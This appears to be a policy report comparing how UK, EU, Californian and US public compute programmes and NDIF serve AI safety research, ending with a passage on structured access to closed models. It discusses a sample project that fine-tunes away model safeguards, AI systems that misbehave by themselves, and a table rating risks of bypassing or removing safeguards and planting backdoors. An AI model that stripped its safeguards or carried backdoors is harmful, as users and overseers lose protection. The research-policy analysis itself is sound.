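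All projects on the AI Research Resource must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Gateway leaders need an employment contract that outlasts the project and an email address from their organisation. For non-academic bodies, there is also a limit on how much of a project's eligible costs the computing time can make up. For a small charity running a feasibility study or industrial research, the limit is 70%, and the charity must fund the rest. Staff salaries would probably cover that share for projects as small as A and B, so the rule would mostly add paperwork.

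The routes for companies seem to conflict with the Bristol contract, which forbids "any commercial use" and requires that Isambard-AI research not be for private or commercial gain. Rapid Access supports AI products nearing launch, and Sovereign AI, the government's investment fund for startups, has offered each successful company up to a million GPU hours on top of any investment. The government may regard development before a sale as non-commercial, or it may have agreed separate terms with the companies, but the published documents contain no explanation. If the government can accommodate companies, it could also agree a written exception for safety researchers who need to withhold dangerous weights.

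Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that startups had also submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total. That is about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The government responded by doubling the computing time available to these companies, some of which are building what Sovereign AI calls frontier models.

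Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" and dual-use systems among its focus areas. Companies undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law, but the offer sets no condition about testing the models they train. A startup selling assurance tools could request a million hours under "trust & assurance", while the open access call had no equivalent heading for a university group studying the same problem.

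### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the project's scope by two questions, which are how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Applicants did not need to present alignment research as materials science or as a contribution to economic growth.

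Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, subject to checks on their finances, legal status and risk of fraud. The safety researcher in Toronto could lead a project here, though not on the American or British supercomputers. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) welcomed independent researchers and said the institute would usually pair them with an organisation to hold the grant.

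Selection had two stages. The institute's staff first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then worked for several weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the full application. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed the application, to avoid having a panel member advocate for the team.

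The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, as the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in 13. By then new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, about £450,000 per project. The number of applications shows strong demand for alignment funding, but it is weaker evidence of a shortage of computing power, because the grants also paid salaries and some funded projects, in fields such as economics and learning theory, may need few GPUs.

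For the projects that do need them, Amazon Web Services (AWS) pledged up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At an assumed £3 per GPU hour, £5 million would buy about 1.7 million hours. Split equally among the 60 projects, that is almost 28,000 hours each, enough to run all of project B more than three times. The Alignment Project's website now also mentions credits for AI companies' APIs.

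The institute's terms also allowed for hazardous work in ways that the Isambard-AI contract does not. Projects investigating new threats were eligible if they were relevant to safety. Applicants could request dedicated hardware "if needed for security or safety reasons", which would help a team that wanted to keep an altered model off shared machines. If a project needed ethics approval, the funders would decide whether work could start before approval was granted.

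The terms on results were looser than UKRI's and less predictable. The institute expected to set any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and advised applicants to clarify the requirements before releasing results. This approach would let project B's team agree in advance to withhold its altered weights, but it could also let a funder hold back findings for reasons unrelated to safety. Recipients own their intellectual property but must grant the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the Project can pass on to others.

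The biggest weakness is that the fund is closed. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Researchers who missed the September 2025 deadline have had no later round to apply to. The supercomputer calls are less favourable to safety research, but Gateway takes applications all year.

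The AI Security Institute has run two other schemes. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, which offers universities and non-profits in any country between £50,000 and £200,000. The fund supports research on AI misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards, and some grants may include computing time. The other scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, chose 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures and is now closed to applications.

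### Whether the corporate funders choose the research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS all support the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. These companies build AI systems or sell the computing that runs them, so they have an interest in which faults researchers look for. This raises the question of whether they could steer the money away from subjects that are awkward for them.

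OpenAI had little opportunity to influence the selection of projects in the first round. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said that its grant did not affect the selection process and went to projects the institute had already vetted. The timetable supports this. Applications closed in September 2025, and the institute planned to make its decisions that November. The government announced the awards the following February, along with OpenAI's and Microsoft's contributions.

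Anthropic and AWS had joined at the launch, so their position depends more on the rules. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for an independent panel but also allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". At least one funder, Canada's AI Safety Institute, directed its own share, contributing up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that handled the money. Reserving money for one country's researchers is fairly harmless, but the same freedom would let a company favour research that posed no threat to its products.

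Some features of the scheme limit this. The institute considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. The coalition also includes governments and philanthropists, so a proposal that one company disliked could presumably get money from elsewhere in the fund. However, the guidance does not require a company to recuse itself when a proposal concerns its own models, and the published terms do not rule out a corporate funder asking for a say over publication.

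The institute highlighted three winning projects. One is an AI system designed to make its reasoning easier to inspect, one applies the economics of incentives to AI, and one aims to make training more predictable. None of them tests a company's product. This is weak evidence about corporate influence, because the institute chose three examples out of 60 and its own research questions favour new methods over audits. OpenAI's announcement described a similar division of labour, in which companies do the work that depends on frontier models and outsiders explore more conceptual ideas. That arrangement would suit the companies whether or not they helped choose the projects.

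The rules leave room for a company to exert influence, but there is no evidence that one did. The institute could largely settle the matter by publishing which funder paid for each project and what criteria each funder applied.

### How the sample projects fare

Project A fits the Gateway route well. The example topics include explainable decisions, and the team wants to publish everything anyway. The project could start in about a month, compared with up to three months for a standard American award. UKRI provides only computing time, so the team would need other funding for the closed model that grades its results. A grant from the Alignment Project could cover both the computing time and the grading model, if the fund reopened and the team won a grant despite the low odds.

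Project B also fits within a Gateway award, with around 2,400 hours left for reruns. The route supports benchmarking, which fairly describes the work. The team should state plainly in its application that it will remove safeguards, and should ask the university to confirm in writing that the team may do this and keep the weights private. The route has a single light-touch review, which makes access easy for this team and also for careless ones.

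The AI Security Institute's terms suit project B better because they allow dedicated hardware and agreed limits on publication. The Alignment Project is an imperfect match, since it concerns systems that misbehave by themselves, while project B is about people who remove safeguards. The Challenge Fund is a closer match, if it is still taking proposals. UKRI could also let the institute review hazardous Gateway projects and approve a plan for handling their outputs.

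The supercomputers do not help project C because they come without access to closed models. The Alignment Project's API credits would cover project C's usage charges, and even the smallest grant, £50,000, would pay for many benchmark runs. But the published terms do not include access to a model without refusals or classifiers. The institute's own staff have priority access to leading models, and OpenAI and Anthropic already fund its grants, so the institute is better placed than NSF to negotiate access to such a model and the publication terms that project C needs.

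## The European Union's AI Factories and California's planned public cloud

The European Union and California have both addressed what kind of AI users of public compute should build, while the rules for the American and British supercomputers contain little about it. The main science call for the EU's AI Factories favours "ethical" AI. A California law passed in 2025 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The European programme already gives out computing time, but CalCompute has no budget, machine or users.

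### How the AI Factories share out computing time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers and allocates part of the computing time on them. An AI Factory is a centre built around one of these machines, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. In February 2026 there were 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

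Companies and scientists apply through separate routes. The size limits below come from EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*, and most other details come from its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

| Route | Main users | Size and length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, startups and beginners | Small amounts | First come, first served, in 2 working days |
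| Fast Lane | Small and medium-sized firms used to supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over 1 to 3 months | First come, first served, in 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with big AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU hours for up to a year | Expert panel, after regular cut-off dates |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, and firms in EU-funded projects | A fixed amount for 6 months | Peer review, after cut-offs about every two months |

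The company routes can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's time and the science route up to 25%. EuroHPC controls only 35% to 50% of the capacity of its older machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The science route therefore gets at most an eighth of those machines' total capacity.

Companies also get answers sooner. A startup that sells safety-testing tools could have 50,000 GPU hours approved within a week, far more than project B needs. A university group doing the same work would have to wait for the next cut-off date. According to a copy of the science call on the funding site Granted AI, it can then take up to another month for access to begin, so a group could wait up to three months, about as long as under the American pilot. Projects that already hold an EU research grant skip the evaluation and get priority.

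No route is specifically for safety or evaluation. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists several other EuroHPC routes. One of these, Benchmark Access, is for testing how well a program runs on a particular machine, not for benchmarking AI models. Evaluation is still a legitimate use of the factories. In a July 2024 statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), EuroHPC gave their purpose as "development, testing, evaluation and validation" of large models. Cybersecurity is also one of the programme's strategic sectors, so project B's team could also describe its work as cybersecurity. But safety researchers have no reserved share of the compute and must compete with everyone else who uses AI in science.

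### Who may apply, and when ownership matters

An organisation is eligible only if it is established in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU funding programmes. For machines bought before 2020, the list of eligible countries in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* includes the United Kingdom, Israel and Tunisia. A British safety team that UKRI turns down could therefore try EuroHPC. The list does not include Canada, so the safety researcher in Toronto is again excluded, at least from those machines.

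The 2024 call that preceded the science route required the lead researcher to have an employment contract lasting at least three months beyond the allocation (EuroHPC JU, 2024). If the current call has kept that rule, independent researchers living on personal grants could not lead projects.

The general eligibility rule does not restrict who may own the applicant. Ownership still matters indirectly for companies, because only small and medium-sized firms get free access through the company routes. Other industrial users pay, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm normally counts a parent company's staff and turnover, so the European office of a large American developer would not qualify.

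The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a separate competition, does have an explicit ownership test. Companies must be established in the EU and "under EU control", according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The ownership test does little to reduce proliferation risk, since a European-owned company could also train a dangerous model or release it carelessly.

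### The ethics condition and who checks it

The EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation in 2024 to create the AI Factories. The European Parliament wanted to admit only proposals for developing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU rules and values. It also wanted the access criteria to draw on the ethics appraisal used in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. In that appraisal, applicants first complete a self-assessment, identifying the ethical issues their project raises and explaining how they will handle them. Ethics experts then screen proposals that raise serious issues.

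Parliament's role was only advisory because the Council of the EU adopts this regulation. The science call from EuroHPC JU (2025) keeps part of the idea, with "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". A focus is weaker than an eligibility rule, since a reviewer might give extra credit to a project on ethical AI without rejecting one that never mentions ethics.

It is also unclear who would check an applicant's claims. EuroHPC JU describes the Playground evaluation as an eligibility check and a technical assessment, finished within two working days. Granted AI's copy of the science call lists a technical review and three criteria for peer reviewers: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. None of these steps is an ethics review. A peer reviewer could raise a concern about misuse under "impact", but nobody is specifically assigned to check for misuse.

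Projects with a Horizon Europe grant are in a better position because they have usually been through the ethics appraisal before they apply for computing time. But that appraisal covers only the project described in the grant proposal. A team that later decided to remove a model's safeguards could get priority access without anyone reviewing the new experiment.

It is also unclear whether the machines can be used for military work. EuroHPC's FAQs contain no rule limiting them to civilian use, and leave detailed conditions to the access policy and each call's terms of reference. In a text on a later amendment to the regulation, the European Parliament (2025) listed defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing, which suggests some support for wider use but does not set a rule of access. A team testing whether models can help with cyberattacks should find out whether military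 work is allowed before partnering with a defence ministry.

Users have fairly light obligations regarding their results. They must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a final report. EuroHPC's general guidance also describes access for "Open Science research", with results available for open access. Like the American pilot's open-results rule, the guidance makes no exception for hazardous model weights.

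### CalCompute's purpose in law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, mainly regulates companies that train models with very large amounts of computing. A separate section provides for CalCompute, which would include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform and staff to run it and support users. At a minimum, CalCompute should foster research that benefits the public and widen access to computing.

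The purpose that SB 53 gives CalCompute includes the word "safe" but does not mention safety research. One version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models part of CalCompute's "primary focus", alongside "equitable innovation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 still described CalCompute as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the final law does not mention testing. The signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025) listed the cluster under "Innovation" and incident reporting under "Safety". A future operator could run CalCompute mainly for medical research and startups and still satisfy the law.

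SB 53 leaves the terms of access to a consortium of 14 unpaid members. The state's Secretary of Government Operations would appoint four members from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 53 reserves no seat for an AI company, although a company employee could presumably serve as one of the technology experts.

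The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. It must recommend "parameters for use", including a process for choosing users and projects. It must also estimate costs, suggest funding sources and describe any proposed partnerships with technology companies. The consortium dissolves once the state agency submits the report to the legislature, so its members would have no formal role in correcting the rules after researchers start working under them.

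Under the law, the University of California is the preferred host for CalCompute and may accept private donations for the project if it takes on that role. Such donations could bring back the problem of donor influence seen in the American pilot. The university is considering AI data centres of its own but has not made a formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). Its San Diego campus already houses the supercomputer centre that leads NAIRR's permanent operations. If the university hosted CalCompute, it might well copy NAIRR's terms, which lack an exception for dangerous results.

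### A report without an official consortium

The whole CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and the 2026 state budget does not include the cluster. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the official consortium cannot form until the project is funded. The January deadline therefore has no legal force yet, although the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still lists the report as due.

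An independent group decided to write a report anyway. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had formed its own consortium with the Government Operations Agency's approval (*California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). Members include researchers from seven California universities. They plan to describe what computing power the state has, who needs more and how institutions could share it.

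The report could be useful, but the legislature's appointing authorities did not choose its authors. That matters for the terms of access because the law reserved six of the 14 seats for labour and public-interest representatives, who might well disagree with university researchers about who should use the machine. Romo's priorities are also broader than safety. He called oversight of AI "a very important aspect" of the project but only a small part of what communities need.

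The Government Operations Agency gave safety more weight in a report published on November 16, recommending that CalCompute provide independent researchers with the computing power to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. This is the clearest official statement so far about who should use the cluster and why. But it is only a recommendation, and it does not specify who counts as independent, how much computing time researchers would get or what they could publish. The three main proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) concern safety standards, emergency shutdowns and AI that improves itself, and none mentions CalCompute.

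The agency wants to fund the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. Because the money would not come from donations, developers would have less opportunity to choose which research to support. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens that METR used to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A publicly funded evaluator would not need to ask a developer for such help.

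The money may take a while to arrive, however. California has until 2028 to certify the verification organisations, and a surcharge cannot raise much until developers start paying those organisations' fees. The surcharge would also fund a computing cluster, whereas METR needed credits for a company's models. CalCompute would also have to buy such credits to make much difference to work like METR's.

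### What each approach would require of project B

An ethics self-assessment that asked the right questions would require project B's team to disclose, before starting, that it intended to remove safeguards and to say who could get the altered models. Even without a detailed review, the operator would then have a written commitment to enforce if the team later posted the weights online.

The self-assessment is weak because applicants decide what counts as an ethical problem. A form about human participants and personal data might not prompt a team to mention altered weights. A team could also report no concerns because it was careless or because it was lying, and the Playground's two-day evaluation would be unlikely to catch either. The self-assessment is therefore more useful for helping responsible teams plan than for stopping dangerous ones.

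The wording of the ethics test could also exclude legitimate work. Project B makes models less trustworthy, so a literal reading of the European Parliament's proposed rule would exclude it, even though its results could help developers build better safeguards. A test based on the purpose of the research would avoid this problem.

CalCompute's statutory purpose would guide the people writing the rules but would impose no direct requirements on project B's team. The team could cite it when arguing that tampering research helps make AI safe. A cautious administrator could use the same word, "safe", to argue that a public machine should not produce models without safeguards. The law does not resolve that disagreement, and it includes no instructions for storing or withholding the weights.

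A purpose written into law is harder to change than one set by an agency. NSF removed the word "safety" from the American pilot's focus areas within two years, without a vote in Congress. California would need to pass another law to remove it from CalCompute's purpose. But the wording had already been weakened between SB 1047 and SB 53, before any machine existed, and the weaker wording has no practical effect without funding.

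The best arrangement for project B would combine a law or founding policy that names safety testing as a permitted use with an application form on which teams state whether their project will produce hazardous models and how they will control them. Someone with relevant expertise would need to read the answers. EuroHPC could add this to its existing application process, while California could include it in CalCompute's rules from the start.

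Projects A and C need less from an ethics check. Project A could use the European science route and publish everything. Project C would gain little from either programme as currently described. Newsom's November proposals would require developers to undergo independent testing, so California, unlike a research funder, could also require them to provide models without safeguards to approved evaluators. An academic team would benefit only if the state let researchers, as well as certified verification organisations, do the testing.

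## Open-weight models on public machines: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Most independent research on the internals of AI models uses open-weight models, because closed ones usually offer outsiders only black-box access. Interpretability researchers need a model's activations and often its gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the model affects its output. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) calls such research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "practically infeasible".

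Open weights solve only part of the problem, because the larger models need so much hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available by then, and the researchers suspect that engineering difficulties partly explain why more papers didn't use them. A team studying one of the largest models may have to split it across several machines and make the experiment work across all of them.

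The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American project that keeps large open-weight models running on shared public machines. It gives researchers free white-box access over the internet, so they can inspect and alter a model's computation without having to store or run the model themselves. NSF funded NDIF through a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a user of NAIRR resources.

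### How a request works

A researcher writes the experiment on their own computer with NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a value of 10. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, so that it produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". On NDIF, such an experiment goes through five steps:

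1. NNsight records the code without running it and converts it into an "intervention graph". The graph specifies which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them and which values to write back. It can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use a late result to change an earlier step that the result depends on.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's front-end server as a small structured text file.
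3. A router passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the requested model. If the model is very large, each GPU receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters.
4. The GPUs run the model and make the researcher's changes at the points the graph specifies.
5. NDIF collects the results and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads only the values the researcher chose to save.

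NDIF already has the model in memory, so users don't wait for it to load. Communication adds about the same delay for models of any size. In the 2024 tests, NDIF was faster than a conventional cluster for models with three billion parameters or more.

Several people can use the same copy of a model at once because each person's changes apply only to their own request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool for similar research. Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's limits on what users can run therefore help make it affordable to offer the service for free.

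### Who may use it, and on what terms

NDIF's *The Fabric* states that the public machines are open to researchers and educators "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator". The safety researcher in Toronto, who could not lead a project on the American, British or European supercomputers, could apparently use NDIF with an American colleague. But lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, which documents an independent tool that connects to NDIF, describes access as limited to US-based users, so the researcher should check first. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

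To sign up, users install NNsight and register for a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. These steps don't include a project proposal or review, whereas a standard NAIRR application can take three months. NDIF asks users to cite its paper and email the team when they publish, but presents these as requests rather than requirements.

In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four language models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, were "warm", which presumably means they load on request. Users can also deploy other open models on demand. NDIF has eight H200 chips and 24 older A40s. The H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 needs 671 even at one byte, so the H200s can't hold both at once.

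The developer's licence still applies to the user. Before sending a request, NNsight must download a version of the model, without its weights, from Hugging Face, where the developer controls access. Anyone studying Llama 3.1 must accept Meta's licence, which includes an acceptable-use policy. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions.

NDIF has no closed models, and users can't permanently change the models it hosts. NNsight supports small training loops, but a team that wants to fine-tune away a model's safeguards and keep the result needs its own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that greater transparency could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. They "strongly urge" responsible use but don't propose a rule or a way to enforce one.

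### What researchers have done with it

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online community. The paper total overstates the contribution of public compute because it includes work by teams that ran NNsight on their own machines.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) extracted interpretable features from Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU. Public collections of sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this job, only covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. The study used a million activations collected with NNsight, probably through NDIF, since neither model fits on a consumer GPU.

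This is the kind of study that would support the case for public compute, but it did not test its method thoroughly on the two Llama models. NDIF let the team examine the models' internals. The team found 17,939 features in one layer of the 70B model and presented three hand-picked examples. It did not run the standard benchmarks because collecting enough activations would have cost too much.

There is some demand for a similar service in Europe. Heithoff and colleagues ran a trial version at a German university for six weeks in 2025. They received 29 applications and accepted 16 researchers from seven countries, whose requests reached more than 700 in one day. Users rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, although models occasionally froze and activations were slow to download. The team also tried to run the service on another university's supercomputer. This was difficult because they lacked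 administrator rights and the machine limited how long jobs could run, while the service is meant to run continuously. A public programme that wanted to offer something like NDIF would probably have to reserve machines for it rather than rely on an ordinary allocation.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

The models a platform offers are part of its terms of access, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The National Research Platform (NRP), an NSF-supported computing network for researchers, offered 11 models in May 2026, according to NRP's *Available Models*. Seven were Chinese, including the five largest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, while the largest non-Chinese model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has 120 billion. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States has no open-weight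 alternative that competes on both price and performance.

There is no general federal ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government was relying on measures such as procurement restrictions. These govern what agencies buy, so they don't obviously apply to a university that downloads free weights for a research project. The government had not added any Chinese developers to the Entity List for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The list names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

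Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet NRP was offering two of the company's models more than a year later. This casts doubt on *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which suggests that listing a company would effectively block American access to its technology. The list mainly controls exports to a company, and downloading the company's published weights is not an export.

State rules could reach further. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The bans were mainly a response to the company's app, and how they apply to weights on a research cluster is less clear. But public universities are state bodies, and their lawyers may interpret the bans broadly, out of caution. The Texas ban could have national effects because the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a partner in NAIRR's permanent operations centre, belongs to a state university.

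Much depends on who operates the machine. ALCF, the Department of Energy's computing facility at Argonne, runs a service that hosts open models. In December 2025 its catalogue included six models from Alibaba's Qwen family. By June 2026 ALCF listed none, and it had replaced the Qwen model in its sample code with one from Meta. It gave no reason. This may have been routine turnover, since ALCF had also dropped some older Llama and Mistral models, but it kept newer models from both families. A researcher can't tell from the catalogue whether a policy exists or how to request an exception. By contrast, CERIT-SC (2026), a Czech public research computing centre, announced in July a preview of Moonshot's new Kimi K3.0 as a "zero-day update".

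The House committees argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They also warn that American companies could come to depend on these models, and that much of the models' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Dependence is a weak reason to restrict research, since a laboratory can keep its downloaded copy whatever the Chinese government later decides. Hidden behaviour is a good reason to keep a model away from sensitive systems, but also to study its internals, where researchers might find what ordinary tests miss. The committees' finding that American businesses already use these models widely makes such research more valuable. The point about extraction is harder to answer, because a public service that hosts the models gives their developers some credibility.

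Opponents of a ban have mostly made economic arguments. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites American concerns about losing cheap models. It also cites Chinese experts who say that restrictions would not stop China's progress. A ban would harm safety research more directly, because without Chinese models, the largest model in NRP's catalogue would have about an eighth as many parameters.

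A reasonable rule would distinguish studying a model from relying on it. Researchers could examine any open-weight model on an isolated machine, while operators kept Chinese models away from confidential data and administrative systems. Operators should publish any restrictions they adopt so applicants can plan for them.

### How far the findings apply to closed models

The lag between open and closed models has become short. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release only five months earlier.

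The models NDIF keeps available are much older. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so anyone using them in December 2026 is studying systems about two years old. NDIF could close much of this gap by hosting newer models. Stored at four bits per parameter, as on NRP, Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes and would fit on NDIF's H200s. Restrictions on Chinese models would make hosting newer models harder and leave interpretability researchers further behind.

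Even with newer models, some findings would carry over to closed models better than others. A method for finding features that works on several open models of different sizes will probably work on a closed model with a similar design. Knowing which neurons control refusals in Llama is much less useful for understanding Claude. Outsiders can't judge how similar the designs are, because companies keep many details of their models secret. Usually only the developer can check whether a result holds for its own model.

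*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed that services like NDIF could eventually host closed models and limit how much data users download, so that nobody could secretly copy the weights. NDIF, which Bau directs, still includes only open models in its published model lists.

### Project A on NDIF

NDIF is a poor fit for the main part of project A, because training transcoders requires a very large number of activations, while NDIF is designed for short requests. In Llama 3.1 405B, one activation vector contains 16,384 numbers, so a million vectors take about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A hundred million would take 3.3 terabytes for a single layer, and the European users already found downloads slow. Project A's model is smaller and fits on one GPU, so the team would do better to download it and use an ordinary allocation.

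NDIF becomes useful when the team wants to check whether its findings hold for larger models. The team could collect a modest sample of activations from Llama 3.1 70B or 405B, alter the features it found and see whether the output changes as expected. Running the 405B model locally would take at least six H200s, which few academics have. The team could start without a proposal and publish everything, provided it accepted Meta's licence.

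Project A studies Google's Gemma 3 4B, so if a result did not appear in Llama, the cause could be the difference in size or design. Deploying the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on demand would be a cleaner first test.

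## Proposals for controlled access to closed models

Researchers usually cannot check whether what they find inside an open-weight model also holds for a closed one. Since 2022, several groups have proposed ways for developers to let outsiders study closed models more closely without giving them the weights. Most of these proposals are meant for developers and regulators, but an agency running a public computing programme could adopt parts of them.

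### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea behind most later proposals. A trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the model, as with refusals, or into its own procedures, as with vetting and monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Both sets work better when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, change the rules and withdraw access.

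The main alternative, publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest, can work badly. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released in 2019. They withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text because its outputs were often offensive. Users either couldn't run it at all or found substitute code online and could run the full model.

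Shevlane suggested that an outside safety researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model, and the developer would return the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. A shorter post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, also suggests special researcher logins and a neutral third party to decide which uses to permit.

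One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a lot of power, including over their critics. Shevlane replies that governments could set the standards and require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. A central hub could also host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may do what. These are good answers, but they depend on institutions that don't exist yet. Until they do, a company can refuse access to researchers it finds inconvenient.

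### What researchers need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) investigates how much access researchers need. Bucknall and Trager collected 30 safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and 36 papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had accessed the model and what they had done with it. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

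Of the 37 papers from industry, 26 studied only models that the researchers or their employer had built. Academics wrote 18 papers, of which ten relied on open models and five on an API. Alignment and interpretability made up 44 of the 66 papers, and none of these relied on an API alone, while five of the 15 evaluation papers did.

These counts understate the problem, because a project that researchers abandon for lack of access leaves no paper. In the interviews, seven academics said that access had affected which projects they pursued, and eight interviewees complained that companies revealed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager describe one researcher who published explanations for a model's odd behaviour, assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. The researcher later learned that the developer hadn't, which made the explanations irrelevant.

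Bucknall and Trager divide access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying, plus a category for background information. They discuss the risks but don't rate them for each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give such ratings in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, using slightly different categories. The last column below shows their ratings matched to Bucknall and Trager's categories.

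| Kind of access | What a researcher can do | Research that needs it | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send many prompts, see the probabilities behind the output, change how the model picks words | Most evaluations, and some work on resistance to attacks | Bypassing safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data or towards a chosen goal | Most alignment research, and tests for hidden abilities | Removing safeguards, planting backdoors |
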